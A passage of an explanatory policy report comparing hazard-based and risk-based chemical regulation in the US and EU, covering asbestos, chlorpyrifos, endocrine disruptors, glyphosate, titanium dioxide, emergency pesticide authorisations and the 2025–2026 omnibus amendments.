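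Chemical companies' associations challenged the rule as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and health groups challenged it as too weak. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the plan about three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* reports that the EPA decided to consider further guidance on protecting workers instead. The campaign group ADAO (2026), one of the challengers, quotes a government lawyer telling the court that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

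The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members in a way that let them sue. The ban therefore stands, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had justified it. They also declined to discuss what the same court's methylene chloride ruling from two months earlier would mean for other rules. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under TSCA to survive an appeal, and points out that older asbestos in buildings remains unregulated.

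A hazard trigger for known human carcinogens would have covered asbestos from the start, so the 35 years between the two bans are good evidence that a risk trigger can fail badly. But the EPA's difficulty in 1991 was the law's least-burdensome requirement, not a shortage of exposure estimates. A legislature can leave that requirement out of a risk-based law, as Congress eventually did. The EU also banned chrysotile without an automatic hazard trigger, through a 1999 directive that named asbestos and required member states to end almost all remaining uses by 2005.

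### The first ten evaluations under the 2016 law

The amended TSCA gives a better idea of how fast a modern risk trigger works. According to JD Supra's *EPA Provides Report to Congress on Its Capacity to Implement Certain Provisions*, the EPA chose the first ten chemicals to evaluate in November 2016. It completed the first evaluation, of methylene chloride, in June 2020 and the last in January 2021. The evaluations therefore took from three years and seven months to four years and two months. The law normally allows three years, with a possible six-month extension.

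An evaluation does not restrict anything by itself. The EPA banned chrysotile asbestos in March 2024, more than seven years after choosing asbestos for review, and restricted methylene chloride in May 2024. The court struck down the methylene chloride rule in September 2026, so nearly ten years of work on that chemical have produced no restrictions that are still in force.

*EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the delays. The EPA set the scope of its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. GAO found that the agency had struggled to recruit and train enough people, and recommended better workforce planning. Delays also affected new chemicals, which companies must submit for review before they start manufacturing. From 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically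 met the deadline for less than 10% of the new-chemical reviews it completed.

### Chlorpyrifos on both sides of the Atlantic

The EU and the United States reviewed the insecticide chlorpyrifos at about the same time, which allows a closer comparison. Farmers used it on fruit, vegetables, soybeans and many other crops. It blocks an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and researchers have linked it to neurological effects in children.

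In 2007 two campaign groups, Pesticide Action Network North America and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the EPA to revoke every limit that allowed chlorpyrifos residues in food, as The Peanut Grower reports. Revoking the limits would effectively end the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops. The EPA proposed revoking them in 2015 but rejected the petition in 2017, after a change of government.

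In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a final rule within 60 days, without "further fact-finding". The EPA revoked all the limits that August. Farm groups and a manufacturer then challenged the decision in the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which restored the limits in November 2023. The court held that the EPA should have considered keeping the limits for 11 crops that its own scientists had identified in 2020 as possibly safe to treat.

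EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) proposed to revoke the limits for everything except those crops, which include apples, citrus fruit, soybeans and wheat (DTN's *EPA Further Restricts Chlorpyrifos Use* (2024)). They accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used on farms between 2014 and 2018, according to Agriculture Dive, though the EPA thought its restrictions could cut total use by 70%. In February 2025, more than seventeen years after the petition, the agency reopened the proposal for another 30 days of public comment (PolicyRisk's *EPA Gives 30 More Days to Yell About Banned Pesticide Comeback?* (2025)).

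The EU had approved chlorpyrifos for ten years from July 2006 and extended the approval while it considered renewal. In a laborious review, officials sent the three applicants 162, 98 and 90 requests for further information, according to the European Commission. In July 2019 EFSA said it could not rule out damage to DNA and was concerned about effects on the developing nervous system. It therefore could not set a safe level, and the EU refused to renew the approval in January 2020.

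That refusal rested on the lack of a safe exposure level, not on a cut-off. Assessors had nothing to compare people's exposure with, so the company could not show that any use was safe. EFSA published its conclusion on human health before the rest of the review was complete, which is the kind of early stop the cut-offs were meant to allow. An ordinary risk assessment can therefore also end early if the applicant bears the burden of proof.

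The EU also had a deadline, because its approvals expire unless officials renew or extend them. A US residue limit normally stays in force until the EPA changes it, so American manufacturers had less to lose from a delay. The EU's deadline was not strict, since officials extended the approval of chlorpyrifos by more than three years, but each extension required a new decision.

### What the comparisons can show

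The asbestos and chlorpyrifos cases don't isolate the effect of a hazard trigger. The EPA lost its asbestos ban because of a demanding legal test, and the EU stopped chlorpyrifos through a risk assessment. Both cases suggest that speed depends heavily on who must prove what, and on whether the product stays on sale in the meantime. They are famous partly because they went badly in the United States, so they are weak evidence about ordinary chemicals.

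The workloads differ as well. The EPA lists more than 86,000 industrial chemicals and had started evaluating 30 when GAO reported. Industrial chemicals also tend to have more uses than pesticides and less documentation of those uses. The EU's national authorities had the equivalent of about 210 full-time staff working on approvals and renewals of active substances. Either side might speed up its reviews by hiring more assessors, without changing the trigger.

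Routine pesticide reviews are a fairer comparison, because the EU and the US assess similar products and only the EU applies the cut-offs. In 2007 the EPA reported that its reviews took 54 months on average, although half took 30 months or less. In 2019 it told the Commission that the average was about six years. EU renewals took 43 months on average, and member states needed another 12 months to reauthorise the products, for a total of 55.

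These figures do not show the large saving that supporters of the cut-offs hoped for. The Commission could not say which system was more efficient. The EU average leaves out the 13 substances that never needed a review and the reviews that were still unfinished, which probably included many of the slowest.

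## Whether a hazardous property can be defined and tested

Under a hazard trigger, officials don't have to estimate exposure, but they still have to decide which substances have the hazard. That is fairly easy when the property is a half-life in soil, but much harder when scientists disagree about what the property is or which experiments reveal it. A company facing a ban also has good reason to prolong the disagreement. Critics of hazard triggers therefore say that they move the dispute from exposure to definitions and tests. Their best example is the EU's ban on endocrine disruptors.

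### A ban without a definition

In 2009 the EU barred pesticides with endocrine-disrupting properties that may harm people, but it gave the Commission until December 2013 to specify how to recognise them. In the meantime, under interim criteria, a pesticide counted as an endocrine disruptor if it was both a suspected carcinogen and a suspected reproductive toxicant. Officials could also include a suspected reproductive toxicant that damaged hormone-producing organs. These criteria were rough substitutes, since a chemical can cause tumours or infertility without affecting hormones. According to PAN Europe's *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)*, the interim criteria never led to a ban.

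The European Commission said in its impact assessment, *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016), that EU law was the first in the world to attach legal consequences to endocrine disruption, and that no regulator had yet set criteria for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had published a widely accepted definition in 2002, but a definition does not establish how much evidence is needed to identify a substance as an endocrine disruptor.

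The Commission missed the deadline. *Setting the right criteria to identify endocrine disruptors*, by the industry association Cefic, attributes the delay to the complexity of the problem, while PAN Europe blames lobbying by the chemical industry. Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014. Its case concerned biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, because the EU's biocides law contained a similar ban and an explicit duty to adopt criteria by 13 December 2013.

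Sweden won its case against the Commission in December 2015. The Commission had argued that its draft criteria had drawn scientific and economic criticism in 2013, and that it first needed to study the effects of different definitions. The judges rejected both arguments (General Court of the European Union, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria*, 2015). They found that the law did not require an impact assessment, and that the deadline would have applied even if it had. Lawmakers had already balanced health against trade, and the Commission could not reopen that decision.

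The ruling established that the Commission had broken the law, but the court could not supply the missing criteria. The Commission adopted criteria for biocides in 2017 and for pesticides in 2018. According to EFSA's *Endocrine active substances*, the biocide criteria applied from 7 June 2018 and the pesticide criteria from 10 November 2018. The pesticide criteria therefore took effect nine years after the ban became law.

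### Four possible definitions

The impact assessment compared four options. A contractor estimated how many substances each would catch, using existing studies.

| Option | Definition | Pesticides caught | Biocides caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the interim criteria | 42 | 16 |
| 2 | WHO definition | 26 | 5 |
| 3 | WHO definition, graded by strength of evidence | 26 in the top category | 5 in the top category |
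| 4 | WHO definition, plus potency | 11 | 3 |

The contractor screened 98 biocides and 324 pesticides (the main report gives 347 pesticides). The pesticide figures leave out substances already barred as carcinogens or reproductive toxicants. Under option 3, only the top category would lead to a ban. The screening put another 84 pesticides in the second category and 46 in the third, where the evidence was weaker. Option 4 would have exempted the less potent disruptors, much as Doe and colleagues propose for other hazards.

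Only five pesticides met both the interim criteria and the WHO definition. The European Commission therefore called the other 37 that met the interim criteria "false positives", and the 21 that met only the WHO definition "false negatives". Those labels are correct only if the screening applied the WHO definition correctly. EFSA later found that two of the "false positives", benthiavalicarb and metribuzin, were endocrine disruptors. Of the nine pesticides that EFSA had identified as endocrine disruptors by summer 2023, the screening had caught only three under the WHO definition. The contractor worked quickly and ran no new tests, so some mistakes were likely. But they show that the number of substances a definition catches depends on how thoroughly the substances have been examined.

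The WHO definition also covered iodine, which is used as a disinfectant. People need iodine to make thyroid hormones, and either too little or too much upsets their hormone levels. ECHA's assessors had concluded that endocrine disruption is not a meaningful concept for an essential element. Iodine is an extreme case, but it shows that a definition that ignores dose can produce an absurd result.

In the eight countries with complete data, the European Commission estimated that option 2 would affect more product authorisations than option 1 (1,356 compared with 1,185), even though it caught 16 fewer substances. Option 4 would affect 606. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups therefore had a great deal at stake in the choice between the options, although it was officially a scientific question.

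Lyssimachou and Muilerman (2016), writing for the campaign group PAN Europe, examined 50 pesticides with some endocrine activity and thought the EU should regulate 31 of them. They expected option 3 to cover only 7 and option 4 only 4. Their figures differ from other estimates partly because they examined a different set of pesticides, and partly because they expected assessors to dismiss many findings as irrelevant to humans or as side effects of other poisoning.

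The criteria the EU adopted are closest to option 2. They cover known and presumed endocrine disruptors, regardless of potency, but not suspected ones.

### What assessors must show

The legal test described earlier requires an adverse effect, a change in the hormone system and a biologically plausible link between them. The link does not need conclusive proof. If a fungicide reduces fertility in male rats and blocks the receptor for male hormones in cell tests, the link is plausible and the fungicide probably meets the criteria. The case would be much weaker if fertility fell only at doses that made the rats severely ill, because the general illness might be the cause.

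Different experiments supply different parts of this evidence. *Thresholds of adversity for endocrine disrupting substances* (Choi, Rotter and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of information, based on a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing data and computer predictions | Comparison with similar chemicals |
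| 2 | Laboratory tests of a mechanism | Whether the substance binds to a hormone receptor |
| 3 | Animal tests of a mechanism | Whether it makes the uterus of a rat grow |
| 4 | Animal tests for harm | A 90-day feeding study |
| 5 | Animal tests over more of the life cycle | A study of reproduction over two generations |

Pesticide companies had often done studies at levels 4 and 5, because the law already required data on general toxicity and reproduction. They had done fewer tests of mechanism. Some of the animal studies were also inadequate, because two-generation studies from before the method was revised in 2001 do not measure all the relevant effects.

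The official guidance concentrates on four pathways: oestrogen, androgen, thyroid and the production of steroid hormones. Solecki pointed out that the human hormone system is much more complex and includes glands and tissues such as the pancreas and kidneys. Even for the thyroid, there was no validated standard test of mechanism in 2023. A pesticide that disrupts hormones can therefore pass, because there may be no good test for the way it does so.

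When the criteria took effect, assessors found that many applications lacked the necessary tests. They paused the reviews while companies ran them, which is known as "stopping the clock". According to EFSA's *Updated peer review of the pesticide risk assessment*, the pause for the fungicide fosetyl lasted 30 months, and experts who first discussed its endocrine properties in June 2020 discussed them again in September 2024. For boscalid, another fungicide, the pause ran from August 2019 to January 2025. PAN Europe complains that officials granted a further request for data in October 2025, and believes the existing studies were enough to identify boscalid as an endocrine disruptor.

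Further tests do not always settle whether a pesticide disrupts hormones. In October 2026 EFSA still could not decide whether the fungicide cyazofamid does so in people and wild mammals, because it lacked reliable data on three of the four hormone pathways (*Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for the active substance cyazofamid*). Results can also differ between species. EFSA concluded in 2025 that the weedkiller phenmedipham meets the criteria for a hormone disruptor in wildlife other than mammals, through its effect on the thyroid, but not in humans (*Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance phenmedipham*).

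### The results so far

The last full tally that Choi and colleagues give, from summer 2023, covers 96 pesticides.

| Finding | Pesticides |
|---|---|
| Endocrine disruptor | 9 |
| Not an endocrine disruptor | 28 |
| Assessment waived | 28 |
| More data needed | 31 |

Nearly five years after the criteria took effect, data were still pending for almost a third of these pesticides. Of the pesticides on which EFSA had reached a finding based on the evidence, about one in four was an endocrine disruptor.

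The number has since grown to at least 20. PAN Europe lists 18 pesticides that EFSA has identified, but omits mancozeb, which was among the original nine, and phenmedipham.

PAN Europe dates the first bans to 2023, when the EU decided not to renew triflusulfuron-methyl, benthiavalicarb, clofentezine and metiram. Their approvals were originally due to expire between 2016 and 2019. The mancozeb ban arguably came earlier, since endocrine disruption was one of the Commission's reasons for refusing it in 2020. The Endocrine Society (2026) and two other societies of hormone specialists count ten bans since 2011. PAN Europe's table also has ten entries, but one of them, asulam-sodium, never had EU approval.

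These bans show that the trigger can work once officials have criteria and data. Whether it is the right trigger depends partly on whether endocrine disruptors have a safe dose. PAN Europe says that they can do devastating harm at extremely low doses, so the principle that the dose makes the poison does not apply to them. Choi and colleagues at Germany's BfR examined four well-studied endocrine disruptors, including metiram and propiconazole, and for each found doses below which test animals suffered no harm through their hormones.

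That is good evidence that some endocrine disruptors can have a safe level, but it does not show that the rest do. Choi and colleagues accept that some thresholds may be very low, and that dose experiments alone may not distinguish a true threshold from an effect too small to detect. Other scientists object that a developing foetus may respond differently from an adult, and that the apparent threshold depends on which effect researchers measure. EFSA recommends a full risk assessment for endocrine disruptors, although the law requires it to help apply a hazard trigger.

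### The new hazard classes

In 2023 the EU added endocrine disruption to the hazard classes in the CLP Regulation. Palermo (2026), in *New CLP Hazard Classes*, lists the additions:

- endocrine disruption in humans, and in the environment
- the PBT and vPvB properties already familiar from the pesticide cut-offs
- persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT), and very persistent and very mobile (vPvM)

"Mobile" substances spread easily through water and can reach drinking supplies. Companies have had to apply the new classes to substances new to the market since 1 May 2025, and to those already on sale since 1 November 2026. They can no longer simply enter "hazard class not assessed" in their REACH registrations. If a substance does not meet the criteria, they should explain why.

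The new endocrine classes have two categories, one for known or presumed disruptors and one for suspected disruptors. The EU has therefore adopted a version of option 3 for labelling, seven years after the impact assessment. Williams (2026), a Commission official, says in the presentation *Regulation 1107/2009* that the first category corresponds very closely to the pesticide criteria. For pesticide applications made after 11 June 2025, member states should normally ask ECHA whether a chemical is an endocrine disruptor as part of a classification proposal. This should reduce the risk that two agencies reach different conclusions about the same chemical.

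The other classes fit pesticide law less well. The CLP tests for PBT and vPvB substances are more cautious than the cut-offs, and in May 2026 officials were still discussing whether to align them. Williams, a Commission official, also doubts that it makes sense to measure persistence the same way for elements and synthetic compounds. An element such as copper never breaks down, so it would count as persistent however harmless a particular use was. For mobile substances, Williams prefers an exposure estimate to a hazard class and calls alignment "a step back", because pesticide assessors already use persistence and mobility to estimate how much of a substance will reach the environment.

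### Glyphosate and the choice of assessor

Expert bodies can reach opposite findings even when a hazard class is long established. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of a link to cancer in humans, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in animals. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. ECHA's experts decided in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen.

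The common explanation for the difference, that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk, is only partly right. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, and does not estimate the danger at ordinary exposures. EFSA also set an acceptable daily intake, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and compared it with people's intake from food. But ECHA assessed only hazard, and it still disagreed with IARC.

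The agencies had looked at different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. The EU agencies concentrated on glyphosate itself and used unpublished studies supplied by manufacturers. IARC and the EU agencies also interpreted some of the same animal data differently. IARC gave weight to statistical trends showing that tumours became more common as the dose rose. The EU agencies gave more weight to direct comparisons between treated and untreated animals, and to whether the tumour rates fell within the usual range for that type of animal.

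If ECHA had agreed with IARC that the animal evidence was sufficient, glyphosate would normally have gone into category 1B and probably been banned under the cut-off. ECHA read the tumour counts differently, and after EFSA found no critical concerns in 2023, the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years, until 15 December 2033.

The choice of assessor can matter as much as the wording of the trigger. California listed glyphosate in 2017 because state law requires it to list substances that IARC considers carcinogenic. The listing would have required cancer warnings, but federal courts blocked them because most other regulators disagreed with IARC.

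### Titanium dioxide and the meaning of "intrinsic"

Courts may also have to decide what counts as a property of a substance. In 2016 France proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's experts preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and in 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers challenged the classification in court, even though it required only a warning label.

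The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that the experts had made an obvious error in judging the reliability of a key study. Rats that inhale enough of almost any dust may develop tumours because their lungs can no longer clear it. The experts therefore had to estimate how full the rats' lungs had been, which depended on the density of the particles. Titanium dioxide particles clump together, and loose clumps take up more room than the same weight of solid material, so using the density of the solid material could make an overloaded lung look normal. To illustrate with invented figures, 4 grams of solid material with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre fill 1 cubic centimetre, while 4 grams of clumps with a density of 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre fill 2.5 cubic centimetres.

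The General Court also held that the classification did not concern an intrinsic property. According to European Coatings, the court attributed the danger to the build-up of particles in the lungs, not to titanium dioxide as a chemical. If this reasoning applied generally, a substance that was dangerous only because of the form or quantity in which people inhaled it might escape classification. Yet asbestos causes cancer largely because its fibres are thin and durable, and few people would say that this makes it less hazardous.

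France and the Commission appealed. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*. The court upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds. It found that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, which was a scientific question, but that the experts had still failed to consider all the relevant factors when they assessed the study.

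*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) states that the court found it unnecessary to examine the part of the earlier judgment on the need for an intrinsic property. European Coatings had incorrectly reported that the court confirmed this requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025), which welcomed the result, argues that the General Court's interpretation therefore remains in force. The legal scholar Bailleux considers the meaning of "intrinsic properties" a difficult question that the higher court left unanswered. Nine years after France made its proposal, the EU had no valid classification and had not settled what counts as an intrinsic property.

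### Whether exposure is easier to agree on

Defenders of hazard triggers reply that exposure estimates are just as contested. A good recent example is the computer models regulators use to predict how much of a pesticide will reach streams and ponds. In 2016 the Commission asked EFSA to base the models on 20 years of weather instead of 16 to 18 months. EFSA finished in 2020, but governments then had to decide how bad a year to plan for.

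By March 2026, according to Williams, seven member states preferred the 80th percentile, eleven preferred the 90th and three had no position. If the models produced one figure for each of the 20 years, about four years would be worse than the 80th percentile and about two would be worse than the 90th. The choice between them depends on how much risk to accept, so more weather data cannot settle it. The Commission hoped for a decision in June 2026, ten years after its original request.

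Solecki also reports that one argument for cut-offs listed by the EU's chief scientific advisers is that exposure models tend to underestimate risk. A risk trigger is open to errors about exposure as well as errors about the hazard, so on this argument a hazard trigger leaves less to dispute.

For endocrine disruptors, however, the hazard trigger requires more knowledge than a risk trigger. Suppose a pesticide reduces the size of rats' litters at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day and has no effect at 5. A risk assessor can divide 5 by 100 and compare people's intake with 0.05 milligrams, without knowing why the litters were smaller. An assessor applying the cut-off has to find out whether the pesticide acted through hormones. The Commission pointed out in its impact assessment that EU law had regulated many of the same harms for years without that knowledge.

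Disagreements about exposure are also easier to work around. If two models predict different concentrations, a regulator can use the higher one until there is better evidence, and the pesticide can stay on sale if it still looks safe at that concentration. The law on endocrine disruptors requires a yes-or-no answer. Approvals are usually extended until that answer is reached, so uncertainty favours the manufacturer.

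This is a weaker objection to hazard triggers in general. Laboratories have long-established tests for mutations, and the persistence cut-offs have numerical limits. Lawmakers could reserve automatic bans for properties with an agreed test, and the same precaution would make sense for AI capabilities. For newer properties such as endocrine disruption, they could set a deadline for supplying the required tests, and a company that missed it would lose its approval. Companies would then have a reason to finish the tests quickly, even if they expected to dispute the results.

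## Whether exceptions and later amendments undo the bans

Farmers may go on using a pesticide even after officials have defined a hazard and found it in the product. Critics of hazard triggers expect this, because they think governments will look for ways around a rule that ignores how much people need a product and how small its risk may be. Supporters reply that the bans are sound and that officials lack the will to apply them. In *More delay in EU's protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026), PAN Europe complains that the EU's pesticide meetings had been at a standstill for over a year. At the latest meeting, in late September, member states banned a single substance, the endocrine disruptor buprofezin.

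Both sides expect many exceptions, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. A more useful test is whether governments make exceptions more often for substances that meet a hazard trigger than for those that fail a risk assessment.

### The exceptions inside the cut-offs

Companies have often asked for the two exceptions to the pesticide cut-offs, one for negligible exposure and one for serious dangers to plants, but have rarely obtained them. The EU appears never to have approved a substance under the second, Article 4(7). Bayer asked for both exceptions for thiacloprid, but the Commission refused to renew the insecticide's approval in January 2020, citing its category 1B classification and the risk that its breakdown products would contaminate groundwater. The manufacturers of mancozeb also failed to obtain an exception later that year.

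One reason is that a substance cannot get an exception under Article 4(7) if it also fails the ordinary assessment, as substances that meet a cut-off often do. On this evidence, the cut-offs hold well once officials apply them. But a company whose request for an exception fails still gains time, because its product normally stays on sale while officials consider the request.

### Emergency authorisations

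National governments have used Article 53 far more. It allows 120-day emergency authorisations, even for an active substance that the EU has not approved, if no other reasonable means would contain a danger to crops. Governments can grant the same authorisation again the next year.

Emergency authorisations were already increasing before the cut-offs existed. PAN Europe counted 59 in 2007 and 310 in 2010, under a similar provision in the previous law. In those years the EU was completing a review that removed most of the older pesticides from the market, many because no company defended them. Hazard triggers therefore cannot explain the increase, which followed the loss of products in general.

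PAN Europe later counted 236 emergency authorisations between 2019 and 2022 for 14 substances that the EU had banned or severely restricted. Nearly half were for neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds. The EU had restricted the main neonicotinoids in 2018 after an ordinary risk assessment found a danger to bees. So the best-known exceptions in EU pesticide law were mostly exceptions to a risk-based decision.

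Whether these were real emergencies is disputed. In 2021 EFSA examined 17 authorisations for neonicotinoids on sugar beet, granted by 11 member states, and found all of them justified, because in each case either farmers had no adequate alternative or pests might have become resistant to the alternatives. But a pest that threatens the same crop every spring is hardly unexpected, and growers who expect another authorisation have less reason to change how they farm.

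The Court of Justice limited the practice in January 2023, in case C-162/21. PAN Europe, another Belgian group and a beekeeper had challenged authorisations that Belgium granted in 2018 for treating seeds, including sugar beet seeds, with neonicotinoids. The EU's 2018 restrictions had expressly banned the sale and use of such seeds outdoors. The court held that Article 53 lets a state depart from the usual conditions for authorising a product, but not from an EU regulation that specifically bans the treated seeds. Within days, France abandoned plans to allow treated sugar beet seeds for another year.

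The judgment does not cover every emergency authorisation. A government can still allow farmers to spray an unapproved substance if it meets the conditions of Article 53. The neonicotinoid exceptions were vulnerable because lawmakers had explicitly banned the seeds, which somewhat supports the view that clear bans are easier to defend in court.

### Candidates for substitution

The rules on candidates for substitution give officials much more room to weigh risks and costs. In its 2020 evaluation, the Commission found that the required comparisons of products with safer alternatives had created a lot of work and hardly ever led to a substitution.

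The conditions described earlier make this unsurprising. Suppose a fungicide controls four diseases on apples, and a safer product controls three of them equally well. Growers would still need something for the fourth, so the safer product could not fully replace the fungicide. Even if it controlled all four, officials might keep the fungicide on the market so that growers could alternate between chemicals and slow the spread of resistance. Each country also decides for itself, so a government that refuses a product puts its own farmers at a disadvantage if neighbouring countries still allow it.

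Officials have used the flexibility of the substitution rules to keep almost everything in use, while the cut-offs have at least discouraged some companies from defending their products. This weakens the critics' argument that rigid rules are to blame for exceptions.

### Chromium trioxide

Chromium trioxide, which factories use to give metal parts a hard, wear-resistant coating, raises the same problem under REACH. It is a known human carcinogen, and since September 2017 companies have needed permission to use it in the EU. Because it has no safe threshold, they must meet the test of benefits and alternatives described earlier.

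In December 2020 the Commission granted a group of suppliers permission for uses of a chromium compound, which also covered many of their customers. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the permission, and in April 2023 the court annulled most of it (case C-144/21). It did so because the application lacked enough information on workers' exposure for the Commission to weigh the risk properly, and because the Commission had not established that alternatives were lacking for all the uses it allowed. The court let the permission stand for up to another year to avoid a sudden halt in production. EU courts had already annulled a permission for lead chromate pigments over the question of alternatives.

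The ruling meant that many customers would need their own permission, which risked overwhelming ECHA with applications. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction that would replace the permission requirement. ECHA's proposal, published in April 2025, would ban chromium trioxide and related compounds except in listed uses that keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. ECHA estimated that this could prevent up to 195 cancer cases a year.

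The court therefore enforced the conditions for an exception, and the Commission responded by planning a different rule, a restriction with binding limits. These limits could protect workers better than a broad permission based on poor exposure data. But under the proposed restriction, a factory whose use is listed would mainly have to meet the limits, whereas the authorisation rules require a company to show that it needs the substance if the substance has no safe threshold.

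### Cosmetics and the chemicals omnibus

The EU has also begun to amend the hazard-based rules themselves. Now that a full revision of REACH has been abandoned, it is changing its chemicals legislation mainly through "omnibus" bills, which amend several laws at once. The sixth package, known as the chemicals omnibus, covers cosmetics, labelling and fertilisers.

Cosmetics law bans CMR substances by default, including those in category 2, which would pass the pesticide cut-offs. A suspected CMR substance can stay if the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety finds it safe in cosmetics. For categories 1A and 1B, the existing law requires more:

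- the substance meets food-safety requirements
- no suitable alternative exists
- the application concerns a particular use with a known exposure
- the scientific committee finds that use safe, taking account of exposure from other sources

In July 2025 the Commission proposed easing these conditions, for instance by dropping the one on food safety, and giving companies longer to withdraw products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2026. Under the deal, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026), CMR substances must come off the market faster than the Commission had proposed.

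CMR substances may still leave cosmetics more slowly than before. According to B.T.'s *EU indgår aftale om sundhedsskadelige stoffer i kosmetik* (2026), the earlier rules banned a substance from cosmetics 18 months after the EU had established that it was a CMR substance. After those 18 months, the deal allows another six months of production and 12 months of sales. If the EU classified an ingredient on 1 January 2028, the old deadline would have been 1 July 2029. Under the new rules, production could continue until 1 January 2030 and sales until 1 July 2030.

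The new deadlines are shorter than the Commission proposed but longer than those they replace, which explains some contradictory headlines. After the Parliament adopted the deal on 22 October 2026, Europa Press' *La Eurocámara respalda acortar los plazos para retirar cosméticos con sustancias peligrosas* (2026) reported that the Parliament had backed shorter deadlines. Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reported that manufacturers were getting more time, in a text less ambitious than the Commission's.

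Ministers gave final approval in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). They also postponed revised rules on chemical labels from 2028 to 2030. The default ban on CMR substances in cosmetics remains. The extra year on sale harms consumers if a newly classified ingredient is dangerous at ordinary doses, but does almost no harm if the classification reflects effects at much higher doses.

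### What the food and feed safety omnibus would change

The tenth package could have a much larger effect on pesticides. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), adopted that December, would amend ten laws on food and feed safety, including the 2009 pesticide regulation. It would keep the list of cut-off properties unchanged but amend three related rules.

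First, the proposal would remove the expiry date from most approvals, which now usually expire after 10 or 15 years unless a company applies for renewal. The exceptions would be approvals of candidates for substitution, of substances approved under Article 4(7), and of substances whose risk assessment left important uncertainties. The new rule would also cover most existing approvals, except where a renewal was already in progress or the company had missed its deadline to apply.

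The Commission could still order a full renewal or a narrower reassessment of a substance. It would have to list the relevant substances within three years after lawmakers changed the approval criteria, or after new guidance or data requirements began to apply. If this rule had been in force when the criteria for endocrine disruptors took effect in November 2018, the Commission would have had until November 2021 to list the pesticides that needed checking.

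The proposal would also widen Article 4(7). The Commission describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording differs in several ways.

| Point | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | To plant health | To plant health or plant production |
| Alternatives that rule out the exception | "Available" means | "Reasonable" means |
| Evidence of need | In the application | In the application or supplied later |
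| Bars it can lift | Certain hazard cut-offs | Apparently any approval criterion |
| Plan to phase the product out | Required | Not required |
| Longest approval | 5 years | 5 years |

According to the accompanying text, reasonable alternatives should have comparable costs, availability and efficacy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fungicide barred by a cut-off costs €100 a hectare and a safer one works equally well for €250. The exception should fail under the present rule because the safer product is available, but under the new rule the manufacturer could argue that the safer product is too expensive to be a reasonable alternative.

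The change to the hazard cut-offs that the exception can lift could matter even more. The present rule lists these cut-offs, and the proposed rule drops the list. Groundwater contamination, one of the grounds for refusing thiacloprid, would then no longer exclude a substance automatically. Users would still have to minimise exposure, and the EU would have to set limits for residues in food. The exception would still not cover the substances it excludes today, such as mutagens and persistent pollutants.

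The remaining change concerns grace periods, the time shops and farmers get to sell or use up stocks after the EU refuses a renewal. The present maximum is six months for sale and another year for use. Where farmers have no reasonable alternative, the proposal would double this to a year for sale and two more for use. It would also allow grace periods when the refusal was based on health or environmental concerns, unless those concerns were immediate and serious. If the EU adopted a hazard-based ban in January 2028, farmers might then be able to keep spraying until January 2031.

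### The Commission's reasons and the objections

The Commission's main reason is a shortage of assessors. Member states spend much of their capacity on renewals, so new and often safer substances wait. Most approved substances have already been through at least one renewal, and the Commission would rather concentrate on those that raise concerns. It also expects a wider Article 4(7) to lead to fewer national emergency authorisations and more equal treatment of farmers in different countries.

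The Commission estimates that the whole package of ten laws would save businesses about €336 million a year from 2027, and a further €93 million a year from 2029 as the pesticide changes take effect. It would save public authorities €661 million a year.

PAN Europe counters that renewals reveal dangers nobody expected. In its response to the proposal, the group counts 54 substances that have lost their approval through the renewal process since 2011 because of risks to health or the environment. The EU had not listed 31 of them as candidates for substitution. Under the proposed rules, the approvals for those 31 would probably have had no expiry date, so their removal would have depended on the Commission choosing to review them. The Commission might have chosen many of them, but it was years late with the endocrine criteria and with its guidance on negligible exposure.

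Unlimited approval would also make delay more useful to companies. Today's expiry dates put some pressure on them, although extensions weaken it. Under the proposal, an approval would stay in force until the Commission acted, much like the US residue limits that helped to keep chlorpyrifos on sale.

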